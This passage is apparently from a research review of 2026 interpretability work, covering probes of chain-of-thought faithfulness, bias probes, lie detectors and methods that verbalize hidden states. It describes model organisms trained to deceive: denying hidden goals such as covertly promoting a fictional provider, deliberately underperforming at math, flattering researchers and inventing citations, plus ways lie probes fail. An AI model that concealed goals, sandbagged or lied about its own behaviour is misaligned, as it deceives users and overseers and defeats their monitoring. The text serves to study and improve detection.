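The results for arithmetic are different. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and tracked when each value became readable. An earlier version of the paper, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024), named two possibilities: a model reaches its answer before explaining it, or while explaining it.

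Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every layer and token position. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems to predict the variable's value from the ten digits. None of the sums in the 2,000 test problems had appeared in training, so a probe could not rely on memorized sums such as 2 + 3 = 5.

Before Qwen2.5-7B began its reasoning, the best probe identified the final answer in 17.9% of problems. During the reasoning, accuracy reached 97.4%. For the intermediate value B, which takes one addition instead of two, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 100%. The pattern held in all nine models tested, which had 3 to 34 billion parameters. In six of them, the best probe before the reasoning scored 17.8% or 17.9% on the final answer, which suggests that these probes had learned little more than which digit was most common. Another version of the problem included a variable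 that the answer didn't require. No probe read its value with more than 44% accuracy, so the models may not have computed it.

A linear probe could have missed the answer, so Kudo and colleagues also copied hidden states from one problem into a run on another, one equation and four layers at a time. They then checked whether the model gave the first problem's answer. It often did when the states came from the written reasoning, but states from the problem statement had little effect. This is much stronger evidence than the probe results alone. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) treats probe results as only suggestive evidence about timing unless a successful intervention supports them.

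The two studies are compatible because their tasks differ. A model can often recognize an anachronism from what it knows about the objects involved, so writing out the reasoning adds little. To compute a sum with an unknown term, it must first work out that term. Kudo and colleagues point out that Cox's probes also struggled on logic, the only task in Cox's study that called for step-by-step work.

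The boundary also depends on the model. Most of the arithmetic models were small, and their prompts included three worked examples that spelled out every step. In the tests by Baherwani and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 solved many longer problems without writing any steps. A stronger model may not need to write out the steps of a two-step sum, even if a small model does.

### Detecting the pull of a hint

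When a prompt contains a hint and the model gives the hinted answer, its reasoning may not reveal whether the hint caused that answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for signs of the hint's influence in the hidden states of Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, presenting them as an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a data tag naming the correct choice.

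They ran every question with and without the hint, then labeled the model's reasoning motivated if it switched to the hinted option, aligned if it would have chosen that option anyway, and resistant if it kept a different answer. For the expert and tag hints, they excluded responses that used words such as "hint" or "expert," so the remaining text did not openly acknowledge the cue.

Before any reasoning, the probes separated motivated cases from all others with an AUROC of 65% to 82%. Motivated cases are harder to tell from aligned ones by reading the finished text, since both end in the hinted answer. On this task, probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the complete response. Probes applied after the reasoning outperformed it, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

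That comparison favored the probes, which were trained on many labeled examples of the same type of hint on the same benchmark, while GPT-5-nano was given only a description of the task. A stronger monitor might also do better. Most of the reported probes were nonlinear, and linear ones generally scored lower, especially before the reasoning. Nonlinear probes are more prone to learning the task themselves, though Mirtaheri and Belkin kept all versions of a test question out of the training data.

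It is also unclear what the probes detect. In an aligned case, the hinted option is the one the model would have picked without the hint, which will often be the correct one. In a motivated case, the hint points to a different option. A probe could separate the two by detecting whether the model represents the hinted option as correct, without detecting the hint's influence. Such a probe would still be useful for flagging suspicious answers, but it would not explain how the hint affected them. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes rely on play any causal role.

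They also trained probes to recover which option the hint had named. At the end of the reasoning, the probes were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, even though the text had not mentioned the hint. In one Qwen example, accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell in the middle to near the 25% expected from guessing, and returned to 95% near the end. Accuracy was also high when the model's final answer did not follow the hint, so the hidden states encoded the hint even when it had not determined the answer.

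*Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* found that linear directions in the middle and late layers capture faithfulness to some extent. Steering along these directions recovered the monitorability of the reasoning at rates of up to 46%.

### Do stereotyped answers reveal encoded bias?

*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) applied probes to gender bias. Each question offered a stereotyped answer, an answer that reversed the stereotype, and an option such as "cannot be determined," which was always correct. One question asked whether someone's mother was more accurately described as very masculine or very nurturing. The researchers trained the probes, which were small neural networks, to predict which type of answer a model had chosen, with and without a chain of thought. Most probes' predictions matched the models' choices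 at high rates. The paper concludes that gender bias remains embedded in the hidden states and that chain-of-thought prompting reduces it only superficially.

The probes can't support that conclusion. The main text describes hidden states from the reasoning, but according to the appendix, the researchers appended the model's answer to the prompt and took the hidden state at that answer. The probes were therefore reading an answer already in the input rather than predicting a coming one.

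The task wasn't completely trivial. The model answered with a digit and the order of the options varied, so the probe needed information about which option the digit referred to. It also had to tell the stereotyped option from the reversed one, which suggests that the hidden states distinguish the two. But a model also needs to recognize a stereotype to avoid it. A model that picks the stereotyped and reversed answers equally often has no overall gender bias by the paper's measure, yet a probe could correctly identify every one of its answers.

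The probes' scores are also high in large part because the models usually chose the correct option, "unknown." On BBQ, one of the four benchmarks, Qwen-7B chose it for about 98% of the test questions when it answered without a chain of thought. A probe that always guessed "unknown" would have matched about 98% of those answers. Two of the four probes in that condition did worse, at 91.8% and 96.9%. Pearman and colleagues excluded Qwen-32B's results on two benchmarks for this reason, but the problem also affects other results. One probe for Qwen-7B scored 100% on StereoSet, a smaller benchmark. Judging from the scores, that test set had about 40 questions, only eight of which had an answer other than "unknown."

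The models' behavior is better evidence of bias. Without a chain of thought, Llama-3-8B chose the stereotyped answer on 40.2% of the ambiguous BBQ questions and the reversed answer on 16.6%. With a chain of thought, the figures fell to 14.8% and 9.1%. To find out whether a bias persists inside the model when it answers "unknown," researchers could test whether the hidden state before the answer leans toward the stereotyped option. They would then have to remove that lean and see whether the model's choices change. Pearman and colleagues reported neither such an intervention nor a control task, and they acknowledge that data leakage may have inflated the probe scores.

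### Encoded but unused, and the reverse

A toy model shows why even a perfect probe can't establish bias. Suppose that a loan model's last hidden state has just two numbers, $h = (g, c)$. The first is 1 for a Black-associated name and −1 for a White-associated one. The second is 1 for good credit and −1 for bad credit. The model approves the loan if this score is positive:

$$s = 0 \cdot g + 1 \cdot c.$$

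| Name | Credit | Hidden state | Probe for group | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-associated | Good | (1, 1) | Black | Approve |
| Black-associated | Bad | (1, −1) | Black | Deny |
| White-associated | Good | (−1, 1) | White | Approve |
| White-associated | Bad | (−1, −1) | White | Deny |

A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ identifies the group every time. But the decision ignores the first number in the hidden state, so changing that number from 1 to −1 never affects the outcome. A control task would not expose this problem, because the hidden state does encode the group.

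Language models learn by predicting text, and a name helps predict whether the next pronoun will be "she" or which country a biography will mention. A model can therefore encode what a name suggests about gender or ethnicity, whether or not its loan decisions depend on it. A probe could detect this information both in a biased model and in one with nearly equal approval rates across groups, such as Tripathy and Buckmann's, so its success alone is not a sign of bias.

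The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the first number means the same thing as before, but the second is now 1 for applicants who live in a certain area and 0 for everyone else. The model denies everyone from that area and approves everyone else. If 80 of 100 applicants with Black-associated names live there, and 20 of 100 with White-associated names do, the model denies 80% of the first group and 20% of the second.

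The probe with weights $(1, 0)$ still identifies the group perfectly, but the decisions depend on the second number, which reflects the area, a proxy for the group. Setting the first number to zero for everyone therefore changes no decisions, and neither does swapping the names. A researcher who ran only these two tests could easily conclude that the model treats the groups alike, despite a gap of 60 percentage points.

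Comparing pairs of applications that differ only in the name makes this harder to notice. Across all 200 applicants, the difference of means is $(2, 0.6)$, where the 0.6 comes from the area. Across the matched pairs, it is $(2, 0)$. Matching gives a cleaner direction for the group, but it removes the only hint of where the gap comes from. A researcher who first compared the groups' denial rates would see the gap, and could then find its cause by changing the area while keeping the name fixed.

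## Classifiers for lies and hidden knowledge, and what they really track

A lie detector for language models is a probe meant to detect, from a model's hidden states, whether the model knows that a statement it has just made is false. A reliable one could catch a model that conceals a goal, or one that knows what influenced its decision and denies it. But researchers need examples of lies to train or test such a probe. A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and a model that says something false may be mistaken. Labeling any example as a lie therefore depends on a claim about what the model believes.

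*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) illustrates the problem using the example of a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. The model may have come to believe this, or it may have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex. It is lying only if it still believes that the sky is another color. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A detector that flags nothing in such a model may therefore be right.

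The same problem affects biased decisions. Suppose an applicant's name changed a loan decision, but the model writes that the name played no part. The statement is false, but the model may have no information about what caused its decision. In that case it is not lying, so even a perfect lie detector would miss the bias.

### Three ways to establish a belief

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, leave aside whether a model intends to deceive. They try to detect knowing falsehoods, which are responses that assert something the model believes to be false. They count a model as believing a statement in a given context if at least one of three conditions holds:

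1. Evidence in the context: the conversation contains clear evidence for the statement. If a software tool has just reported three failed tests, a model that announces that every test passed is stating a knowing falsehood.
2. Neutral elicitation: the context contains some pressure to deny the statement, and the model affirms it with high probability once researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible.
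3. Belief instilled by training: the model predicts a body of training text well, and could not do so without having internalized the statement. The text may come from the model's original training or from researchers who added a belief later.

EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a lie-detection competition that used the second approach. The organizers questioned a model several times without pressure to lie and took its consistent answer as its belief.

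Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood contextual when the evidence against it is in the context, so that anyone can label it from the transcript without knowing which model wrote it. They call all other falsehoods introspective. "I have no hidden goal" can be an introspective falsehood, because the same sentence can be true of one model and false of another, and a monitor that reads only the text cannot distinguish the two cases.

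### Objections to the idea of a model's belief

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. One reason is that deceptive behavior can be a reflex. An opossum plays dead without any idea what predators think, whereas a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the opossum. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the other party seems to know and see whether the behavior changes.

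Role-play also makes it unclear whether a model's false statement is a lie. In one widely used honesty test, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has reason to lie to the president about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with narration about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would most likely write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI researcher. The model may be playing a part, much as an actor speaks false lines without lying.

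A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop that identity. When they told it to pretend to be Qwen, the effect was much weaker. This is a problem for neutral elicitation, which assumes that the belief stays the same when the pressure is removed. If the pressure changed the belief, the model's statement under pressure was sincere.

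Looking for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent removes the need to prove a motive, but Smith and colleagues point out that all three difficulties remain. They also doubt that a model's beliefs are always well defined. In their view, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict the system's behavior. Observers can usually guess what an animal wants and infer its beliefs from its actions. With a chatbot, they are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and they can observe only its words. Several combinations of goals and beliefs might predict the same words, with no further fact to decide between them. Smith and colleagues suggest that models that take actions may be easier to interpret, because an action can contradict a statement.

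Levinstein and Herrmann raised similar doubts earlier. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that they showed that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones misclassified negated versions of the training statements. Someone who believes that Paris is in France also disbelieves that Paris is not in France, so a probe that fails to reverse its score when a statement is negated is not measuring belief.

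### Lies that models learned in training

Cooney and colleagues tried to build model organisms that meet the belief requirement. They trained 13 models of seven types from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. One type assumes the user is a woman and denies knowing the user's gender. Another does badly on math questions in English and denies underperforming. These models discuss the secret in their chain of thought and deny it in their answer. The researchers kept only the responses in which the chain of thought showed the belief.

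Since the models had learned from examples of such reasoning, they might have been reciting it. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested whether the belief affected new tasks, such as translating a sentence into French when the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Of the models trained to assume a gender, the older Qwen version used it in 60% of cases and the newer one in 78%. On 94% of new math problems, the math models reasoned about underperforming.

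The researchers acknowledge that this approach limits them to studying lies that are detectable in some setting. To show that a model holds a hidden belief, they need a setting where the belief becomes visible.

They reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 50%. They built one of their two hidden-state probes using factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. Its median score fell from 85% on lies requested by a prompt to 52% on the trained models. The other probe reads the hidden state at the model's yes-or-no reply to "did you lie?", and its score fell from 81% to 65%. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82% by reading the chain of thought, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible there.

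Both probes had a median AUROC of 75% on the trained models, so they often scored lies above honest answers, but the preset threshold was in the wrong place. The two probes declined for different reasons. The first performed near chance even when a model was prompted, without extra training, to hide the user's gender, so it could not handle this type of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 85% in that case, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. Cooney and colleagues concluded that such detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other auditing tools.

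### The same denial, true and false

Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results with more data and a larger probe. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing knowing falsehoods, with labels that depend only on the context or on well-known facts. For each model, they trained several kinds of probe on the hidden states these transcripts produced. The largest, which they call the axial probe, is a small transformer. It reads six layers at every token of the last exchange, while a typical linear probe reads a single hidden state.

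To score a denial, they removed the model's chain of thought and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" They ran the probe once with "Yes" filled in as the reply and once with "No," and used the difference between the two scores. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out.

In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. The axial probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 99.5%. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the true denials. But comparing two models can be misleading. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found that a text-based detector caught 89% of lies when the data mixed models but only 2% when the lies and honest answers came from the same model. The detector had learned to recognize the models. This is less of a concern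 for a probe that never trained on the denials, but the two models' scores could still differ for reasons unrelated to lying.

A second test avoids the problem by using a single model, whose system prompt states whether the user is an enterprise or a free customer. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the model to steer enterprise customers who ask about graphics processors toward Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to deny doing so. They trained it to behave like the original model with free customers. In validation, it recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 relevant answers to enterprise customers and in none of 159 to free ones. It denied having the goal in both cases.

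With the enterprise line in the prompt, the axial probe reached an AUROC of 99.7% and caught 94% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate. With the free line, where the denial was true, it flagged only 2% of the denials, and the AUROC fell to 75%. The weights were the same and the prompts differed by one line, so neither the model's identity nor the topic of the question can explain the difference. This is the best evidence so far that a probe can track something close to whether a model is knowingly saying something false.

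An auditor who tested this model only as a free customer would find nothing, even though the weights contain the hidden goal. The enterprise line activates both the goal and a learned rule to conceal it, so the probe may be detecting the rule rather than the goal. The model also learned to reveal its goal when a user supplies a password. Running the probe on those honest admissions would help show which of the two it detects.

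The other seven models came from Cooney and colleagues, and the results varied widely. The table also includes a simpler method called self-report, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and to denying that it was untruthful.

| Hidden behavior | AUROC of axial probe | Lies caught by probe | Lies caught by self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 99.7% | 94% | 89% |
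| Deflects requests that harm animals | 94% | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers' work | 91% | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 91% | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 90% | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is male | 83% | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is female | 81% | 48% | 74% |
| Underperforms at math | 63% | 5% | 6% |

At a false-positive rate of 2%, the median share of lies caught was 40% for the probe and 39% for self-report. For hidden goals, then, reading the hidden states was no better overall than asking the model and checking the probabilities of its possible replies.

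Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the math model doesn't believe it has the hidden goal when someone simply asks about it. They note that the AUROC rose from 63% to 93% when an earlier turn included a math question and the model's poor answer. But the transcript then contained visible evidence of the behavior, so the model's denial no longer depended on introspection alone. A second method, a language model trained to interpret hidden states, also did worst on the math model, which gives their explanation some support. The explanation is still risky, because every lie in the test came with a chain of thought that stated the goal, and the researchers accepted this as proof of belief for the other models. If they set that proof aside whenever a probe fails, no result can count against the probe.

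On the seven shared models, the axial probe's median AUROC was 94%, compared with 75% for Cooney's "did you lie?" probe. For this comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues left in the chain of thought, which states the hidden goal in these lies. Single-layer linear probes trained on the new data reached medians of 74% to 86%, depending on the layer, so the axial probe's larger size accounts for a good part of the improvement. On the math model, the axial probe scored about 4 points below Cooney's.

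### Censored answers and answer keys

Some models from Chinese developers repeat official positions on politically sensitive subjects. Hollinsworth and colleagues put 90 questions on such subjects to five Qwen models and Kimi K3, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood. On every model except the smallest, all four types of probe separated clearly false answers from clearly truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98%. On the four larger Qwen models, the axial probe flagged 86% or more of the false answers and at most 4% of the truthful ones. Self-report was weaker here, with AUROCs of 70% to 96% on the Qwen models, so the hidden states provided some information that self-report did not.

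These figures apply only to clear cases, because the researchers excluded the 81% to 92% of each model's answers that the judge scored neither very high nor very low. The truthful answers also came from few questions, only two for one model. And the judge assessed whether an answer was false, not whether the model believed otherwise. The same model sometimes answered the same question truthfully, which suggests that it did believe otherwise in at least some cases.

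Another test established what a model believed by asking it exam questions neutrally and keeping those it answered the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers then told the model that the answer key marked a different option. When the model switched answers without mentioning the key, they asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key and filled in "Yes" as its reply. On seven of nine models, the axial probe flagged 53% to 97% of these lies and at most 7% of the honest replies. As with the hint probes of Mirtaheri and Belkin, the probe may have detected a wrong answer rather than the influence of the key.

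### Truth, obedience and likely words

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that usually accompanies truth. To test for this, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs (*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, 2026). Five were present-day types, such as a flat-earther, five came from fiction and five from history. Each model answered about 100 questions per character, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, giving 8,916 responses in total.

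They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. By this standard, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says that the Earth is flat. Smith and colleagues would hesitate to call that deception. The reason for the definition is practical, since users receive the same false information either way. But it also means a probe can fail this test by correctly tracking the character's beliefs.

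In the original responses, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt. A probe could therefore do well by recognizing the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers also inserted both answers after the character prompt. They then built three further tests in which truth runs against a suspected confounder:

- Likelihood: the prompt includes examples of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them. The model then becomes more likely to give the false answer than the true one.
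- Persona belief: the system prompt assigns the model a character who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13. It does not tell the model to say so.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)," breaks the formatting rule, and the false answer, "[11]," follows it.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A score near 0% means the probe almost always rated the false answer as more truthful. The researchers tested nine probes besides their own, eight from earlier work and one adapted from those eight for chat conversations.

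| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 63% | 61% | 98% | 62% | 7% |
| The same statements in a chat | 90% | 89% | 100% | 79% | 11% |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 86% | 44% | 40% | 75% | 17% |
| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 92% | 82% | 59% | 100% | 7% |
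| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 94% | 82% | 72% | 64% | 39% |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 90% | 33% | 100% | 99% | 14% |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 91% | 90% | 64% | 100% | 3% |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 55% | 33% | 79% | 100% | 5% |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 20% | 66% | 64% | 0% | 96% |
| New probe | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

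Eight of the nine earlier probes scored below chance on compliance. The ninth did not, but it failed two other tests, where its scores were reversed. The character-belief explanation does not apply here, because nobody believes that 7 + 6 is 11. In most training data for these probes, the honest answer also follows the rules, so training did not require the probes to distinguish honesty from rule-following. Cooney's "did you lie?" probe passed the likelihood and persona tests but failed the compliance test and the test in which both answers followed the same character prompt.

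The new probe is an ordinary linear probe that differs from earlier ones in its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues used simple facts about cities, Spanish translations and chemical symbols. A third of the examples were affirmative statements and a third were negated ones. In the remaining third, the system prompt told the model to answer a yes-or-no question incorrectly, and the label recorded whether the answer was factually correct. The obedient answer in these examples was false and had more than 99% of the probability, so a probe that tracked obedience or likelihood would get them wrong.

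The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because the training data targeted both confounders directly. The 98% score on characters absent from that data is more impressive. The new probe also scored 90% or above on the two Gemma models with both kinds of character prompt. But other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, Cooney's probe scored nearly perfectly on all three confounder tests but only 17% when both answers followed the same character prompt. The tests also cover only facts about the world, so they do not show that the new probe would detect a model lying about its own goals.

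### Different lies may need different probes

If probes learn whatever separates lies from honest answers in their training data, a probe trained on one kind of lie may miss another. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 linear probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the facts, the layer, the tokens and the pair of instructions that told the model to be honest or dishonest. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance.

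The researchers then wrote instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and dishonesty under pressure. Across ten test datasets, the standard probe had a mean AUROC of 68.9%. The best single probe reached 72.1%, and choosing the best specialized probe for each dataset raised the mean to 79.7%. Instructions about pressure produced the largest gain, raising the AUROC from 37.4% to 69.7% on questions where a model contradicts known facts under pressure. Because the researchers chose the best probes after seeing the results, part of the gain may be luck. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that similar gains are possible when the kind of deception is known in advance.

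When a deception probe fails on new kinds of lies, the cause may be the direction it learned rather than missing information in the hidden states. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on deceptive role-play in Llama 3.1 8B. It reached an AUROC of 87% on one insider-trading test, 71% on another and 61% on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained directly on those three tests reached 95%, 94% and 87%, so the hidden states did distinguish the deceptive answers. Restricted to between 8 and 15 well-chosen dimensions, the role-play probe nearly matched the directly trained probes on the two harder tests. But choosing those dimensions required labeled examples from the new tests, which an auditor looking for an unknown kind of lie would not have.

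The results of Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that a larger probe trained on broad data can detect many kinds of lie, but the share of lies their probe caught ranged from 5% to 94% depending on the hidden goal.

### How often a flag would be right

Even the best of these figures can produce mostly false alarms. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are lies, $r$ the recall (the share of lies that the probe flags) and $f$ the false-positive rate. The chance that a flagged answer is a lie is

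$$P(\text{lie} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

In the Bird Labs result, the probe had 94% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, then 100,000 answers include 100 lies, and the probe flags 94 of them. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 honest answers, which is 1,998. Only 94 of the 2,092 flags are right, or about one in 22. With the median recall of 40% and the same false-positive rate, about one flag in 51 would be right.

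For half the flags to be right at 94% recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. The Bird Labs test could not have measured a rate that low, because it had only 434 honest answers, so a single false alarm would give a rate of 0.23%. Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. An earlier deception probe reportedly caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set its threshold, and correcting it reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2%.

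A probe's flags are much more reliable when lies are common. If an auditor has reason to think that one denial in ten is false, the same probe with 94% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would be right about 84% of the time when it flags a denial as false.

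## Translating hidden states into words, and checking the translation

A probe detects only what a researcher trained it to detect. An auditor who doesn't suspect that a loan model responds to applicants' hobbies will not train a probe for hobbies. Other methods try to put the contents of a hidden state into words, so that an auditor can find things nobody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders give a list of learned features, the Jacobian lens gives single words, and activation verbalizers give free text. Free text can express far more than a list, but it is much harder to check.

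### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the basic version, it computes one number for each direction and then adds up the directions in those proportions:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, the $d_i$ are the learned directions, or features, and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes $\hat{h}$ toward $h$ while keeping most of the $f_i$ at zero. The features aren't labeled in advance, so a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most and guesses what they have in common.

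Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because individual neurons, the units inside the feed-forward parts of a network, often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them as overlapping directions, which a sparse autoencoder might separate. The results have been mixed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the features have unpredictable gaps in coverage, so there may be no feature for the concept an auditor needs. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, an informal commentary, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for finding and steering concepts.

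*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) disputes the need for such a decomposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover the circuit that researchers first presented as an example of superposition, and now considers that interpretation a mistake. In the image model whose last layer once looked hopelessly mixed, ordinary architectural improvements made 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main function when their positive and negative activity was counted separately. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

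Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. The percentages also describe neurons rather than the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no special meaning. If neurons are readable, researchers might be able to trace a decision through the ones that write to a hidden state, but that would not make the hidden state readable on its own.

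### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens, an older method, applies a model's unembedding matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if it came from the last layer, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. The results are often meaningless in the earlier layers because the direction for a concept changes from layer to layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduced Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which corrects for that change.

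Suppose someone slightly changes one number in the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final hidden states at that position and every later one. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. Each entry gives the shift in one number of a final hidden state per unit of change in one number of the earlier one. The researchers averaged this table over 1,000 prompts, over starting positions $t$, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onward:

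$$J^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(p,\,t,\,t') \in S}\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{(L)}}{\partial h_t^{(\ell)}},$$

where $L$ is the last layer and $S$ is the set of combinations of a prompt $p$, a starting position $t$ and a position $t'$ no earlier than $t$.

To read a hidden state, they multiply it by this matrix and treat the result as a final hidden state:

$$\text{lens}\left(h_t^{(\ell)}\right) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}\left(J^{(\ell)} h_t^{(\ell)}\right)\right).$$

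Here norm rescales the vector, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top-ranked tokens are those that this hidden state would, on average, make the model more likely to output, immediately or later.

Averaging across prompts separates a general tendency to say a word from the concept's role in one prompt. If a prompt asked for the letter A whenever the applicant was a woman, information about gender would push the model toward "A" in that prompt. Across a thousand unrelated prompts, such prompt-specific effects largely cancel out.

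In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. As the model counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done," which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness." In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens gave mostly noise, and in the last few it showed the token the model was about to write.

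Each direction in the lens corresponds to a single token, so a concept such as "loan-to-value ratio" has no direction. The paper describes extensions to longer phrases. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes another method, which builds a direction for each candidate phrase from its text and ranks the candidates by how well they match the hidden state. As a check, the researchers swap in a different hidden state and see whether the ranking changes. The method is less suited to finding unexpected concepts because it takes its candidates partly from the input text.

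A concept's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model is not using it. The paper reports that most of a model's features lie outside the part of the hidden state that the lens describes, and that a model can still write fluently and make many automatic inferences when researchers suppress that part. An applicant's name might affect a loan decision through such automatic processing without ever appearing on the list. When a word does appear, researchers can test its role by swapping the hidden state's components along two lens directions, leaving the rest unchanged, and observing what the model does.

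### Activation oracles

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's hidden states as input and describes them. *LatentQA* trains one to answer questions, using hidden states paired with questions and answers that the researchers could write because they knew what was in the other model's context. For example, if a hidden instruction tells that model to talk about quantum mechanics, the correct answer to a question about its next topic is "quantum mechanics".

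Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this approach to a wider range of tasks and called the resulting models activation oracles. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe the procedure. The oracle is a copy of the model under study, known as the target, with a small set of additional trained weights. Its prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question. At an early layer, software adds the target's hidden state $h_k$ to the oracle's own hidden state $r_k$ at each placeholder:

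$$\tilde{r}_k = r_k + s\,\lVert r_k \rVert \frac{h_k}{\lVert h_k \rVert}.$$

The target's hidden state contributes only its direction, which is scaled to the length of the oracle's hidden state. Normally, $s$ is 1. The oracle then writes an answer as usual. It learned to do this from about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the text around a hidden state.

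An auditor can ask an oracle anything, but the question may suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a model took an applicant to be an immigrant could give a plausible guess without using the hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their own oracles' scores by about 10 points. When they asked one oracle about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, the oracle made up an unrelated story about a memorable brand name.

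### How a natural-language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published a method, the natural-language autoencoder, that needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two language models. The activation verbalizer describes a hidden state in a short text, and the activation reconstructor estimates the hidden state from that text alone. If the text leaves out too much, the reconstruction will be poor, so the researchers can use the quality of the reconstruction as a training signal for any hidden state.

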